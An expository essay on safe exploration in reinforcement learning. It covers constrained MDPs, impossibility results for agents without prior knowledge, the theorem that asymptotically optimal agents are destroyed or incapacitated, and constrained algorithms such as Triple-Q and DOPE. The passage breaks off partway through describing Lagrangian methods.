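# Can an agent guarantee safety in an environment it has no model of?

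## What a safety guarantee is, and why it needs some prior knowledge

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Everything the agent acts on is called the environment. At each time step, the agent observes the environment's current state, such as a robot's position and speed or a patient's blood sugar, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. A policy is a rule for what to do in every state, and learning means finding a policy that collects a lot of reward. Where safety matters, each step also has a cost, a number that measures harm, such as zero for an uneventful step and one for a collision.

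*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes the difficulty of learning about harm by trial and error. An exploring agent takes actions whose consequences it does not understand well, and a bad choice may destroy it or trap it in a state it cannot leave. Common exploration rules do not account for this risk. Some pick actions at random, and others treat anything the agent has not tried as if it were good. Safe exploration is the attempt to learn about an environment while staying within safety limits throughout.

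Agents also differ in what they learn. A model-free method learns which actions to take, or how good they are, without learning to predict what happens next. A model-based method learns a world model (or dynamics model), which predicts the next state from the current state and an action, and then plans with it. After enough falls down a staircase, a model-free wheeled robot has a low score stored for "forward" at the top step. A robot with a good world model can predict that "forward" ends in mid-air and reject the action without trying it. This is roughly why many people think safety requires a model. But a robot that builds its model from scratch has no data about stairs before its first visit to them, so its prediction there is a guess.

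### The constrained Markov decision process

The usual mathematical description of such a problem is a Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the rewards. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and not on anything earlier. The constrained version adds a cost $c$ and a budget $d$, and the task is to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

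$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H} r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H} c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d .$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $r$ is the reward, and $H$ is the length of an episode, which is one run from a starting state to the end. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over all the runs the policy could produce.

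A policy can meet a limit on average damage even if some episodes far exceed it. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common ways to write the safety constraint, and the choice makes a large practical difference. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives a small example. An agent can go left, which earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, or go right and stop. If expected damage is limited to five units, the best policy goes left with probability 5/6 each time. Damage then averages five units, but one in six episodes does none and about 16% do ten units or more. If the limit of five must hold with probability one, the best policy is to go left exactly five times and then right, so every episode does five units of damage.

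### Four kinds of guarantee

A safety guarantee is a proven bound on the chance or amount of harm that holds under stated assumptions. The bound can apply on average over episodes, at each step, over the agent's whole lifetime, or only after learning ends.

Averaging over episodes hides the scatter in the left-or-right example, and it can also let very cautious episodes cancel out reckless ones. Many proofs allow this because they bound the sum of violations across all of training. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, point out that an algorithm can alternate between the two and have a total violation of zero while being unsafe in every second episode. This happens in practice too, because the underlying optimisation methods tend to oscillate around the solution. Müller and colleagues therefore count only the positive violations, so that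 cautious episodes cannot offset unsafe ones.

A low risk at each step does not guarantee a low risk over a whole run. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of disaster per step, independently each time. Its chance of surviving 10,000 steps is $0.999^{10{,}000}$, about 0.005%, or one in 22,000. To survive that long with 99% probability, it would need a per-step risk of about one in a million. Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2021) warn in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* that if an agent is only safe with high probability at each step, a long enough run will contain a dangerous action with probability one.

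Their own target is the lifetime guarantee, meaning that with probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent never takes a dangerous action, however long it runs. One way to meet this guarantee is to allow a risk of $\delta/2$ on the first step, $\delta/4$ on the second and so on, since these add up to no more than $\delta$. This works only if the agent becomes more certain about which actions are safe quickly enough to stay within the shrinking risk limit.

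For a single episode, the matching constraint caps the probability that at least one step is unsafe. This probability never exceeds the expected number of unsafe steps, so limiting the expected number to 0.01 also limits the probability to 1%. But limiting the probability to 1% doesn't limit the expected number to 0.01. A robot that crashes in 1% of its runs and then stays in an unsafe state for 1,000 steps has a 1% chance of an unsafe step but an average of ten unsafe steps per run.

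*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) extends a model-free method to cover both sorts of constraint. If the initial policy is safe, the paper's proof limits how far the policy can exceed its constraint throughout training, with confidence that falls linearly with the number of updates. With an error chance of one in 100,000 per update, confidence is 99% after 1,000 updates. The guarantee bounds each policy's rate of harm. If the constraint permits a collision in 1% of episodes and each update uses 1,000 trial runs, the guarantee allows about ten collisions per update, which hardly matters in a simulator.

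The weakest kind of safety guarantee covers only the final policy. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) distinguishes a "relaxed" version, in which the returned policy may slightly exceed the cost limit, from a "strict" one, in which it may not exceed it at all. Even the strict version doesn't restrict what the agent does during training. That may be enough for an agent that trains in simulation, but one that learns on a real road or on Mars can do harm while it is still learning. In *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023) use the example of a Mars rover to argue against guarantees that hold only on average as well, since one violation may end the mission and leave no later episode to make up for it.

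### Why no agent can start from nothing

Suppose an agent must choose among $n$ actions. Exactly one is safe, the others destroy the agent, and it can't tell from its observations so far which one is safe. There are then $n$ possible worlds. In world 1 the first action is safe, in world 2 the second is safe, and so on.

Let $p_i$ be the probability that the agent picks action $i$. This probability may depend in any way on what the agent has seen. The agent has seen the same things in all $n$ worlds, so $p_i$ is the same in each, and the agent's chance of survival in world $i$ is $p_i$. The $p_i$ add up to one, so the smallest is at most $1/n$, and no policy can guarantee a better chance of survival than that. Choosing uniformly at random gives exactly $1/n$ in every world, so the best possible guarantee is $1/n$, or 10% with ten actions.

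This holds regardless of the agent's intelligence, memory or computing power, and whether its learning is model-free or model-based. A model-based agent in this position has $n$ candidate models that fit its data equally well, and it will learn which one is right only when it is too late to use that knowledge.

The two-action version of this argument is known as the "heaven and hell" problem. In *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes*, Osband and Van Roy (2016) give the agent one choice, after which it receives either the maximum reward of one at every step or nothing, for ever. If each action is equally likely to be the good one, no algorithm can have an expected regret (the reward lost compared with the best policy) below $T/2$ over $T$ steps. This holds even if the agent knows everything about the problem except which action leads to which outcome. *Nonparametric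 General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a similar pair of environments to prove that the general reinforcement learning problem is not learnable, and *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves a theorem about the danger to agents that explore everything.

Whether an agent can learn to act safely by first watching someone else depends on what that person does. In a proof in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026), a demonstrator always takes action 0, which gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 gives 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. The recordings from both are identical, however long they run. Compared with the best action, a learner that picks action 1 with probability $p$ loses $(1-p)/2$ on average in the good environment and $p/2$ in the bad one, and the larger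 of these is never below 1/4. A single trial of action 1 would show which environment the learner is in. In this toy problem the trial loses at most half a point, but where the wrong action is fatal, the agent cannot safely try it.

Warning signs help only an agent that already connects them with danger. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives the example of tigers, where "a tiny bit of prior knowledge" is enough to tell which option is safer. A worst case over $n$ worlds may also be too pessimistic if some worlds are more likely than others. An agent with good reason to put 90% on world 3 can pick action 3 and survive with 90% probability. But the 90% is itself prior knowledge, and the guarantee is only as accurate as that number. If all $n$ worlds are equally likely, every policy has an average survival probability of exactly $1/n$.

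The argument depends mostly on the assumption that mistakes are final. In a reversible environment, the agent can always return to where it was, so it can try the actions one by one and will know the safe one after at most $n-1$ mistakes. Osband and Van Roy list several precise versions of reversibility. An environment is communicating if, for any two states, some policy leads from the first to the second, and ergodic if every state is reachable from every other under every policy. Resetting the agent after each episode has much the same effect. Heaven and hell are both irreversible states, meaning that the agent cannot return from them to where it was.

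Most of learning theory assumes reversibility in some form. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) sort the known ways around the heaven-and-hell problem into three groups: assuming that errors are recoverable, relying on prior knowledge, and getting external help. The first two overlap, because knowing that every error is recoverable is itself prior knowledge about the environment. The agent cannot safely test this by experiment, since finding an irreversible state by trial means entering it.

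Knowing which states are harmful is not enough either. Roderick and colleagues give their agent this information from the start, but it still has the hard problem of working out which states make harm unavoidable, and that depends on the consequences of its actions. For example, a tightrope walker who has just lost balance is still unharmed but will fall whatever they do next. This need to know consequences is probably the best intuitive reason to think the missing knowledge must be a predictive model.

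### "Doing nothing is safe" is a piece of knowledge

The $n$-action argument fails if waiting is safe and the agent knows it, because the agent can then wait instead of gambling. But if waiting is just one of the $n$ unlabelled actions, the agent doesn't know it is safe, and the calculation is unchanged.

In many systems, doing nothing is not safe. A drone that stops its motors falls, and a car whose driver does nothing at motorway speed leaves the road. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, explicitly assume that their agent can abstain at any time and that abstaining always brings a reward of exactly zero. Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues assume an emergency stop that returns the agent to its starting state from anywhere, but they acknowledge that the human intervention it requires may be too expensive to use often in hazardous places.

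Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, give one algorithm for a learner with this sort of knowledge and another for a learner without it. If the learner knows a policy that meets the constraints with room to spare, and knows that policy's costs, the first algorithm keeps the expected cost within budget in every episode with high probability. If such a policy exists but the learner does not know it, the second algorithm still learns well but breaks the constraints while learning, by a total amount that does not grow with the number of episodes. They consider it realistic to assume that the learner knows such a policy, because many applications have a "do-nothing" policy that violates no constraints.

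Before each episode, the safe algorithm computes a pessimistic estimate of a promising new policy's cost, then chooses randomly between that policy and the known one, with probabilities that keep the average cost within budget. If the budget is 10, the known policy costs 8 and the new one might cost 40, the algorithm can run the new policy with probability 1/16, because $\tfrac{15}{16}\cdot 8+\tfrac{1}{16}\cdot 40=10$. If the known policy costs nothing, the probability rises to 1/4.

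So "safe in every episode" still refers to an expected value. In one episode out of 16, the agent runs a policy that may use four times the budget. Liaw and Plaut observe that methods of this kind generally need a limit on how bad a violation can be and a known amount of slack. If a mistake can be arbitrarily bad, the permitted probability of trying anything new goes to zero.

*Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) shows how regret depends on the margin $m$ by which the known policy stays under budget. This is a rare theoretical result in which a single number measures prior knowledge. Let $M$ be the largest margin that any policy could achieve. Every algorithm that is safe in all $T$ episodes must have regret of at least the order of $\sqrt{T}/M + 1/(mM)$, and the paper's algorithm matches this bound up to logarithmic factors.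 Halving $m$ doubles the second term, which grows without limit as $m$ approaches zero.

An agent may know some safe actions and still be unable to learn about any others. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (2024) considers the case in which even complete knowledge of the actions the agent knows are safe would reveal nothing about the rest. The agent can never justify trying a new action, so it loses a fixed amount in every round compared with the best safe action. Liaw and Plaut prove a similar result for their abstaining agent. If every situation it meets is far from the familiar one, either it never acts, which is safe but forgoes all the benefit, or it acts and risks a loss that grows with the distance.

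### What remains in dispute

Researchers agree that a safety guarantee needs some prior knowledge, but they disagree about what form it must take. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) argue in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* that the agent needs a model, because without one it can learn about unsafe transitions only by trial and error, which inevitably breaks the constraints. Roderick and colleagues agree that an agent with no knowledge can't guarantee that even its first step is safe, but they count a safe set as an alternative to knowing the dynamics.

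The necessary knowledge can take several forms. A well-calibrated model predicts the next state with error bars that contain the true state with a stated probability. A safe set is a set of states and actions within which the agent can remain forever without harm. A rover, for example, can start from one and enlarge it. A similarity assumption bounds how much the consequences of similar situations differ, so that experience in one situation is evidence about others like it. A fallback policy is a cautious policy, assumed safe, that the agent switches to when it is unsure. A mentor is a person or system that the agent can ask for the right action in the current situation.

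The dispute is partly about what counts as a model. Yang and colleagues define an "uncertain model" as anything that assigns a set of possible next states to each state and action. Under that definition, a safe set is already a very vague model, in which a state inside the set leads to some state in the set and a state outside it could lead anywhere. With a definition this broad, "safety needs a model" becomes nearly true by definition. Fallback policies and mentors are harder to count as models, because someone can know that a policy keeps costs below 8 without any idea which states it passes through, and a mentor may well have a model that the agent never acquires.

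Both camps also seem to face the same requirement. Yang and colleagues prove that an agent can expand its safe region beyond what its current model supports only if data from inside the region is informative about what lies outside it. They establish this link by assuming that the dynamics are continuous, which is a similarity assumption. Without such a link, an agent with a vague model can't expand its safe region, and neither can an agent that has only a safe set.

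A safety guarantee might require a probability of at least $1-\delta$ that the agent never causes irreversible harm. The question is whether some prior knowledge can secure that guarantee in every environment consistent with that knowledge, without letting the agent predict the next state, while still allowing it to learn something worth learning. Without the last condition, the answer is trivially yes, because an agent can meet the others by never leaving its safe set.

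## An agent that tries everything in an unknown world

In the heaven-and-hell problem, the agent makes a single blind choice. An agent that runs for longer can collect evidence, but *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, by Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Marcus Hutter, shows that an agent that meets a well-known standard of successful learning cannot use this evidence to learn which actions are dangerous and then avoid them. The standard is that the agent is guaranteed to eventually act optimally in every computable environment. Given one assumption about the environment it is really in, such an agent will with probability 1 either be destroyed or lose the ability to be destroyed, which the paper calls being "incapacitated".

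### What "eventually optimal" means

The theorem covers far more than Markov decision processes. An environment here is any rule that gives the probability of the next observation and reward from the whole history. It is computable if a program can calculate those probabilities to any desired accuracy. The environment's behavior may change over time, the agent may never meet the same situation twice, and the environment is never reset.

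Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The value of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\mu$, after a history $h$ that ends just before step $t$, is a weighted average of the rewards still to come:

$$V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h)=\frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma_k r_k\ \Big|\ h\Big],\qquad \Gamma_t=\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma_k .$$

The weights $\gamma_k$ express how much the agent cares about each future step. Dividing by $\Gamma_t$ gives a steady reward of 1/2 a value of 1/2. Let $V^*_\mu(h)$ be the value of the best possible policy from the same history. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two standards. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap $V^*_\mu-V^\pi_\mu$ goes to zero in every environment in the class, and weakly asymptotically optimal if the running average of the gap does. A weakly optimal agent can keep making serious mistakes forever, provided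 the share of its time they take up shrinks to zero.

Both values in the gap start from $h$, so the gap excludes losses caused by earlier mistakes. Suppose an agent has two buttons. Green gives a reward of 1/2 each time, and red destroys the agent, after which every reward is zero. Once the agent has pressed red, even the best policy gets zero reward from there, so the gap is zero. An agent that presses red on its first step is therefore optimal from then on. Lattimore and Hutter pointed this out themselves and thought it unavoidable when learning in environments with inescapable states. Regret would include the loss, since it grows by 1/2 at every step compared with an agent that had stayed on green. Plaut and colleagues criticise measures that exclude earlier errors in this way, because such measures don't account for whether a better policy would have led to better states.

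### Why the agent must try everything

The standard also gives the agent a reason to press red. Suppose there is a second world where red pays 1 for ever. An agent that has only pressed green cannot tell the two worlds apart, and if it never presses red, it earns 1/2 for ever in the second world when it could earn 1. To be eventually optimal in both worlds, it must press red, which kills it in the first. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* already contained an informal version of this conclusion, that an agent either falls into a trap or is not asymptotically optimal. Cohen, Catt and Hutter made it precise and extended it from traps to any event.

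Their theorem needs two definitions. An event is *accessible infinitely often* if the agent keeps getting chances to follow some fixed recipe for causing it. Formally, there must be a computable policy, a kind of situation that a program can recognise, a number of steps $k$ and a probability $\varepsilon > 0$. The situation must recur forever, and each time it does, following the policy for $k$ steps must cause the event with probability at least $\varepsilon$. An event can be accessible even if the agent always avoids it. If a cliff is ten steps from a place the agent keeps returning to, falling off is accessible infinitely often, because the agent could walk to the cliff and step off each time it returns.

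The *No Heaven* assumption is that in the true environment, no way of acting has a value approaching 1, which would mean near-maximal reward forever. The button world satisfies this assumption because the best value the agent can get is 1/2. If green gave a reward of 1, nothing could be better, so the agent would have no reason to test red.

The theorem for strongly optimal agents is that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible. The proof goes as follows.

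1. Take any computable policy, such as "press red $m$ times in a row", and any recognisable situation that recurs for ever. Suppose the agent carries out this policy from this situation only $n$ times in its whole life.
2. Construct a second environment that matches the true one until the agent completes trial number $n+1$, and pays 1 for ever afterwards. A program can count trials, so this environment is computable too.
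3. The agent never completes that trial, so it sees the same things in both environments and acts the same way. By the No Heaven assumption, its value eventually stays below 1 by some margin. Yet in the second environment it comes within one action of heaven again and again, and at those moments the optimal value is 1. The gap does not close, which contradicts the guarantee.
4. The agent must therefore carry out every such policy infinitely often, including the recipe for its own destruction. Each attempt succeeds with probability at least $\varepsilon$, so the chance of surviving $N$ separate attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N$, which goes to zero.

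Step 3 compares the values one action before the end of the trial so that discounting can't reduce the prize. An induction on $m$ shows that the agent keeps reaching this point. The version for weakly optimal agents is slightly weaker because it covers only dangers whose opportunities take up a positive share of the agent's time.

In effect, the proof repeats the indistinguishable-worlds argument indefinitely. If each press of red has a 1% chance of killing the agent and otherwise gives no reward, one press is not enough to rule out a treasure, because it might come on the hundredth press or the thousandth, and by then the agent would probably be dead.

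The theorem doesn't specify when any of this will happen. An agent that presses this red button with probability $1/t$ at step $t$ would never stop for good, but it would press only about 14 times in its first million steps and would have an 87% chance of surviving them. Its chance of survival would fall to one half only after about $10^{30}$ steps. Exploring this rarely doesn't meet the standard, though, because a treasure might require two presses in a row, and this agent would average only one double press in its infinite life, even if red never killed it. The known agents that do meet the standard therefore have ways of exploring for long stretches.

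"Incapacitated" also covers more than the word suggests. The paper uses it because a person or an autopilot with no means of destroying itself has lost a great deal of ability, though it acknowledges that the word doesn't suit a chess program. But the definition also covers a robot whose owners have fenced off the cliff, and an agent that gets safer with practice. If an agent's $n$th visit to the edge kills it with probability $1/2^{n+1}$, it has at least an even chance of living for ever. The definition counts its destruction as inaccessible because that probability eventually falls below any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$. The theorem rules out lasting survival only where the danger stays at or above some fixed level.

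### Three exploring agents that have world models

Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq are the main agents the theorem covers. All three are Bayesian, so they start with a prior probability for each candidate environment and update it as observations come in. Each candidate is a complete predictive model of the world, so these agents do have world models.

This gives them little protection in the button world. Suppose an agent assigns 99% probability to "red is fatal" and 1% to "red gives a reward of 1 forever". Pressing green provides no evidence about red, so these probabilities stay the same until the agent presses red.

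Thompson sampling picks a candidate at random according to its probability, follows that candidate's best policy for a while, and then picks again. Each draw has a 1% chance of selecting the treasure model, so 63% of such agents will press red within 100 draws and more than 99% within 500. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) proved that the expected gap goes to zero under this method. The paper left open whether the method is weakly optimal in the sense defined above, although Cohen, Catt and Hutter list it as weakly optimal.

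BayesExp explores whenever its expected information gain exceeds a threshold that falls towards zero. Information gain is how far an observation shifts the agent's probabilities. In this example, pressing red would settle the question, and the expected gain is about 0.08 bits. That figure stays fixed while the threshold falls, so the agent eventually presses red.

Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, is more likely to explore when it expects to gain more information. It considers "expeditions" of every length, with longer ones less likely. In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) proved that Inq is strongly optimal as long as it does not become ever more farsighted. Nobody had previously known whether any policy could be strongly optimal. If we use natural logarithms and the exploration constant of 1 from their experiments,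 Inq would press red with at least 5.6% probability at every step, so it would have at most a 6% chance of lasting 50 steps.

Given the same two candidates, an agent that maximises expected reward values red at 0.01 and green at 0.5, so it never presses red. It has the same world model as the other three agents, which correctly assigns 99% probability to the danger, and differs from them only in its rule for exploring.

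Hutter's AIXI is this sort of reward maximiser, with all computable environments as candidates. It isn't asymptotically optimal, because it may stop exploring. Cohen, Catt and Hutter illustrate this with an agent that can choose a familiar action with a reward of 1/2 or an unfamiliar one that yields 0 until some unknown time and 1 afterwards. The agent's prior assigns probability 1/2 to that time never coming. At the first step, testing the unfamiliar action has an expected value of about 0.59, so it is worth trying. After a failed test at step 100, the probability that the action will never yield a reward is at least 102/103. Another test then has an expected value below 0.46, so the agent stops testing.

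That seemingly sensible caution depends on the prior, and a button agent that gave the treasure model 60% would press red at once. A prior can also make an agent too fearful. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* constructs a "dogmatic prior", which makes hell so likely after any departure from a chosen policy that the agent sticks to that policy unless its prospects are already very poor. Such an agent could keep predicting only a third of the bits in a sequence correctly, which is worse than random guessing.

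Cohen, Catt and Hutter also ran simplified versions of the three exploring agents on a ten-by-ten grid. Some cells held dispensers that gave a reward of 1 three times out of four, and others held traps that gave −30 forever. The agents' priors gave each unexplored cell a one-in-four chance of being a trap, but they still explored until they fell into one. The paper's alternative, an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor, did better. Curiosity had been an advantage in the 2019 experiments, which had no traps. In those, Inq matched BayesExp and beat Thompson sampling on a twenty-by-twenty grid, where finding the reward mostly meant visiting new cells.

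### Assuming that every mistake is recoverable

The usual solution is to assume that the agent can recover from anything. Leike and colleagues' *recoverability* condition requires that an agent that behaves as badly as possible for a long time and then switches to the best policy ends up with nearly the value it would have had by behaving well throughout. Under this condition, and mild conditions on the discounting, Thompson sampling's average regret per step goes to zero. *On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality*, a shorter account of the same work by Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, concludes that every countable class of recoverable environments is learnable.

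With a standard discount factor of 0.99, an agent places 99% of its weight on rewards in about the next 460 steps. A mistake that takes 1,000 steps to repair therefore eliminates nearly all of the agent's discounted value, so it never counts as recoverable under this condition, however long the agent lives.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter have a more basic objection. An algorithm that wrongly assumes bell-curve noise will often do only slightly worse as a result, but one that wrongly assumes every mistake is reversible may fail catastrophically, because under that assumption it ignores the possibility of catastrophe. I think this is right, but it only counts against making the assumption without checking it.

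People can sometimes make the assumption true. The paper compares this to parents keeping a child's surroundings safe enough that the child could break an arm but not their neck. The people who set up the environment, rather than the agent, then need to know what is irreversible.

Later theory still assumes that an agent can recover from its mistakes. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) gives an algorithm whose regret grows as slowly as any reasonable algorithm's can, but only where every state remains reachable. The paper lists removing that condition as an open direction.

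### What remains when the class is narrower

The authors largely agree with the objection that nobody needs an agent to be optimal in every computable environment. One of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from a great enough height. He never tested this, so he was not asymptotically optimal. They take the theorem as a reason for safety researchers to choose a goal other than asymptotic optimality.

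No real machine meets the theorem's premise. Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic program can be even weakly optimal in all computable environments. For any deterministic program, there is an environment that runs a copy of it and gives a reward of 1 only for actions the program doesn't choose. Cohen and colleagues note that a similar argument rules out strong optimality for programs that use randomness. Inq is computable only for smaller classes of environments, such as finite ones.

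In a smaller class of worlds, the danger depends on which worlds remain. The proof requires worlds that match the true one up to some trial and then turn into heaven. If the class contains only two worlds, one where red is fatal and one where it gives a reward of 1 forever, the agent no longer has to try everything infinitely often. But it still has to press red once, which kills it if red is fatal.

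If red never gives more reward than green in any world in the class, the agent can be optimal in all of them without touching red. A truthful label on the button would also work, because the agent could read it before deciding. So would a known ceiling on rewards. If the agent knows that no reward can exceed 1/2, it has no reason to leave green. The ceiling is prior knowledge that makes the agent safe without helping it predict what happens after red, and it gives the agent no way to learn what red does.

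Every formal goal Cohen, Catt and Hutter knew of that was more ambitious than matching a mentor would doom the agent in general environments. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) still found very little theory for agents that get only one attempt in a world with irreversible actions.

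## Constrained Q-learning and other methods without a dynamics model

Most algorithms for constrained problems reset the agent after every episode, so a bad episode does limited damage and the agent can learn from it. With resets, even a model-free method can have a strong-sounding proof. Wei, Liu and Ying (2021) presented Triple-Q in *A Provably-Efficient Model-Free Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. It was the first model-free algorithm with a proof of "zero constraint violation" that learns without a simulator. Earlier model-free proofs relied on a simulator, which can be as hard to build as a world model.

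### How Triple-Q chooses actions

A Q-value is the total reward an agent can expect over the rest of an episode if it takes a certain action in a certain state and then follows its policy. Triple-Q keeps one table of Q-values for reward, $Q$, and a second table, $U$, for utility, which is 1 minus the cost at each step. In a five-step episode, a cost budget of 2 therefore becomes a requirement of at least 3 units of utility.

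After each step, the agent moves the entry for its last action towards what it has just observed:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-w_t)\,Q(s,a)+w_t\big(r+Q(s',a')+b_t\big).$$

Here $s'$ is the state the agent reached, $a'$ is the action it takes there, and $w_t$ is a weight that decreases as the number of visits $t$ grows. The formula uses $s'$ only after the agent has reached it, and the agent could not have predicted $s'$ from either table.

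The term $b_t$ is an optimism bonus, which is largest for actions the agent has rarely tried. Both tables also start at the highest possible value. This encourages exploration, but because the utility table gets the same bonus, an untried action looks as rewarding and as safe as possible.

The third "Q" is a virtual queue, a single number $Z$ that tracks how far the agent has fallen short of the required utility $\rho$. After each batch of episodes, the algorithm sets

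$$Z\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;Z+\rho+\epsilon-\bar u\big),$$

where $\bar u$ is the batch's average estimated utility per episode and $\epsilon$ is a safety margin. The agent always picks the action with the highest $Q(s,a)+\frac{Z}{\eta}U(s,a)$, with $\eta$ a constant. A long queue therefore makes it care more about safety.

The queue starts at zero, so the agent chooses actions for reward alone throughout the first batch. Each batch in a run of $K$ episodes has $K^{0.6}$ episodes, so in a run of a million, the agent ignores the constraint for nearly 4,000 episodes, however much harm it does.

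### What "zero violation" means

The theorem assumes that some policy exceeds the required utility by a slack $\delta$, but the agent doesn't need to know the policy or the slack. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per episode, regret over $K$ episodes is at most of the order of $\frac{1}{\delta}H^4\sqrt{SA}\,K^{4/5}$, up to logarithmic factors. Good model-based algorithms have regret that grows as $K^{1/2}$. Halving the average loss per episode takes 32 times as many episodes when regret grows as $K^{4/5}$, compared with four times as many at $K^{1/2}$.

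The violation guarantee requires a long enough run:

$$K\ \ge\ \left(\frac{16\sqrt{SAH^6\iota^3}}{\delta}\right)^{5}.$$

With 10 states, 2 actions, 5 steps, a slack of 0.5 and the logarithmic term $\iota$ set to 1, the root is about 559 and the bracket about 17,900, so the guarantee starts after about $1.8\times10^{21}$ episodes. Running that many would take 58,000 years at a billion episodes per second. The paper actually uses $\iota=128\log(\sqrt{2SAH}\,K)$, which raises the threshold to about $6\times10^{52}$ episodes.

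The condition comes from the safety margin, $\epsilon=8\sqrt{SAH^6\iota^3}/K^{0.2}$, which must be at most half the slack for the proof to hold. In a run of a million episodes, with $\iota$ still set to 1, the margin is about 282 units of utility, although an episode can yield at most 5. The threshold is a worst-case requirement of the proof, and the algorithm may well behave acceptably much sooner, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

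Even beyond the threshold, "violation" means the sum of all shortfalls minus all surpluses. An agent that falls one unit short in each of its first 1,000 episodes and exceeds the requirement by 0.01 in each of the next 100,000 has a total violation of zero. Müller and colleagues object to this kind of cancellation. In a footnote to *Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Constraint Violations*, Agarwal, Bai and Aggarwal (2021) likewise point out that a Triple-Q agent with zero violation can still break its constraints early in learning. So Triple-Q's guarantee applies to a long-run total and doesn't make the agent safe while it learns.

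### A model with a safe baseline policy

Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021), in *DOPE*, present an algorithm that, with high probability, keeps the expected cost within budget in every episode. An earlier version of the paper called it OPSRL. The algorithm counts how often each action has led from one state to another, and puts error bars around the resulting probabilities, which gives it a well-calibrated model. It then plans with a deliberately pessimistic cost:

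$$\bar c(s,a)=\hat c(s,a)+\beta_c(s,a)+H\,\beta_p(s,a).$$

The first term is the estimated cost, the second is the uncertainty about that cost, and the third is the uncertainty about the next state, multiplied by the episode length. An action the agent has rarely tried therefore gets a high cost estimate, whereas Triple-Q would give it a low one. To keep this pessimism from stopping all exploration, the algorithm is optimistic about rewards and about which of the plausible models is true.

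With pessimism alone, the agent would have nothing it could safely do in the first episode, so the algorithm also starts with a baseline policy that stays strictly within budget and that policy's exact expected cost. Bura and colleagues say that knowing a safe policy is necessary because the constraint must always hold.

Algorithms that learn a model but have no known safe policy still violate their constraints, so the model alone does not explain the difference from Triple-Q. Both algorithms in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) estimate the dynamics, but only the one given a strictly safe policy avoids violations throughout learning, with high probability. The same is true of Stradi and colleagues' two algorithms. Agarwal and colleagues also accept early violations from their model-based algorithm, because its first estimates are poor.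 *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a learned model in a shield, and warns that without prior knowledge of the dynamics, violations may not be entirely avoidable and the agent may have to take more risks to learn.

A baseline without a model does better. Suppose the budget is 3 per episode, the baseline costs 2 on average, and no five-step episode can cost more than 5. An agent can run any policy in a randomly chosen third of the episodes and the baseline in the rest, since $\tfrac23\cdot2+\tfrac13\cdot5=3$. This is the mixing trick of Stradi and colleagues with the worst possible cost in place of an estimate, and it requires no predictions. A model-free learner could explore in that third of the episodes, and every episode, including the first, would meet the budget in expectation.

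Safety thus comes from the baseline and from knowing that harm in one episode is bounded. A model lets the agent leave the baseline sooner, because one set of transition counts is enough to evaluate every policy, including those it has never run. How soon it leaves also depends on how it uses the model. When Bura and colleagues implemented the zero-violation algorithm from *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, it was so pessimistic that it kept choosing the baseline for long stretches. Zuo and Stradi note that a thin margin has a similar effect.

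*Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) extends the guarantee of safety in every episode to problems with very many states by assuming that the dynamics are linear in known features. Like earlier methods that used a table of transitions, its algorithm is given a safe policy, which it deploys whenever its estimates are too uncertain.

### Lagrangian methods and Constrained Policy Optimization

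A robot's positions and speeds vary continuously, so it can't keep a table with one row per state. Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks instead, and the proofs above no longer apply. The most common constrained version is the Lagrangian method, which puts a price $\lambda$ on each unit of cost:

1. The agent runs its current policy for a batch of episodes and records rewards and costs.
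2. It adjusts the network to increase average reward minus $\lambda$ times average cost.
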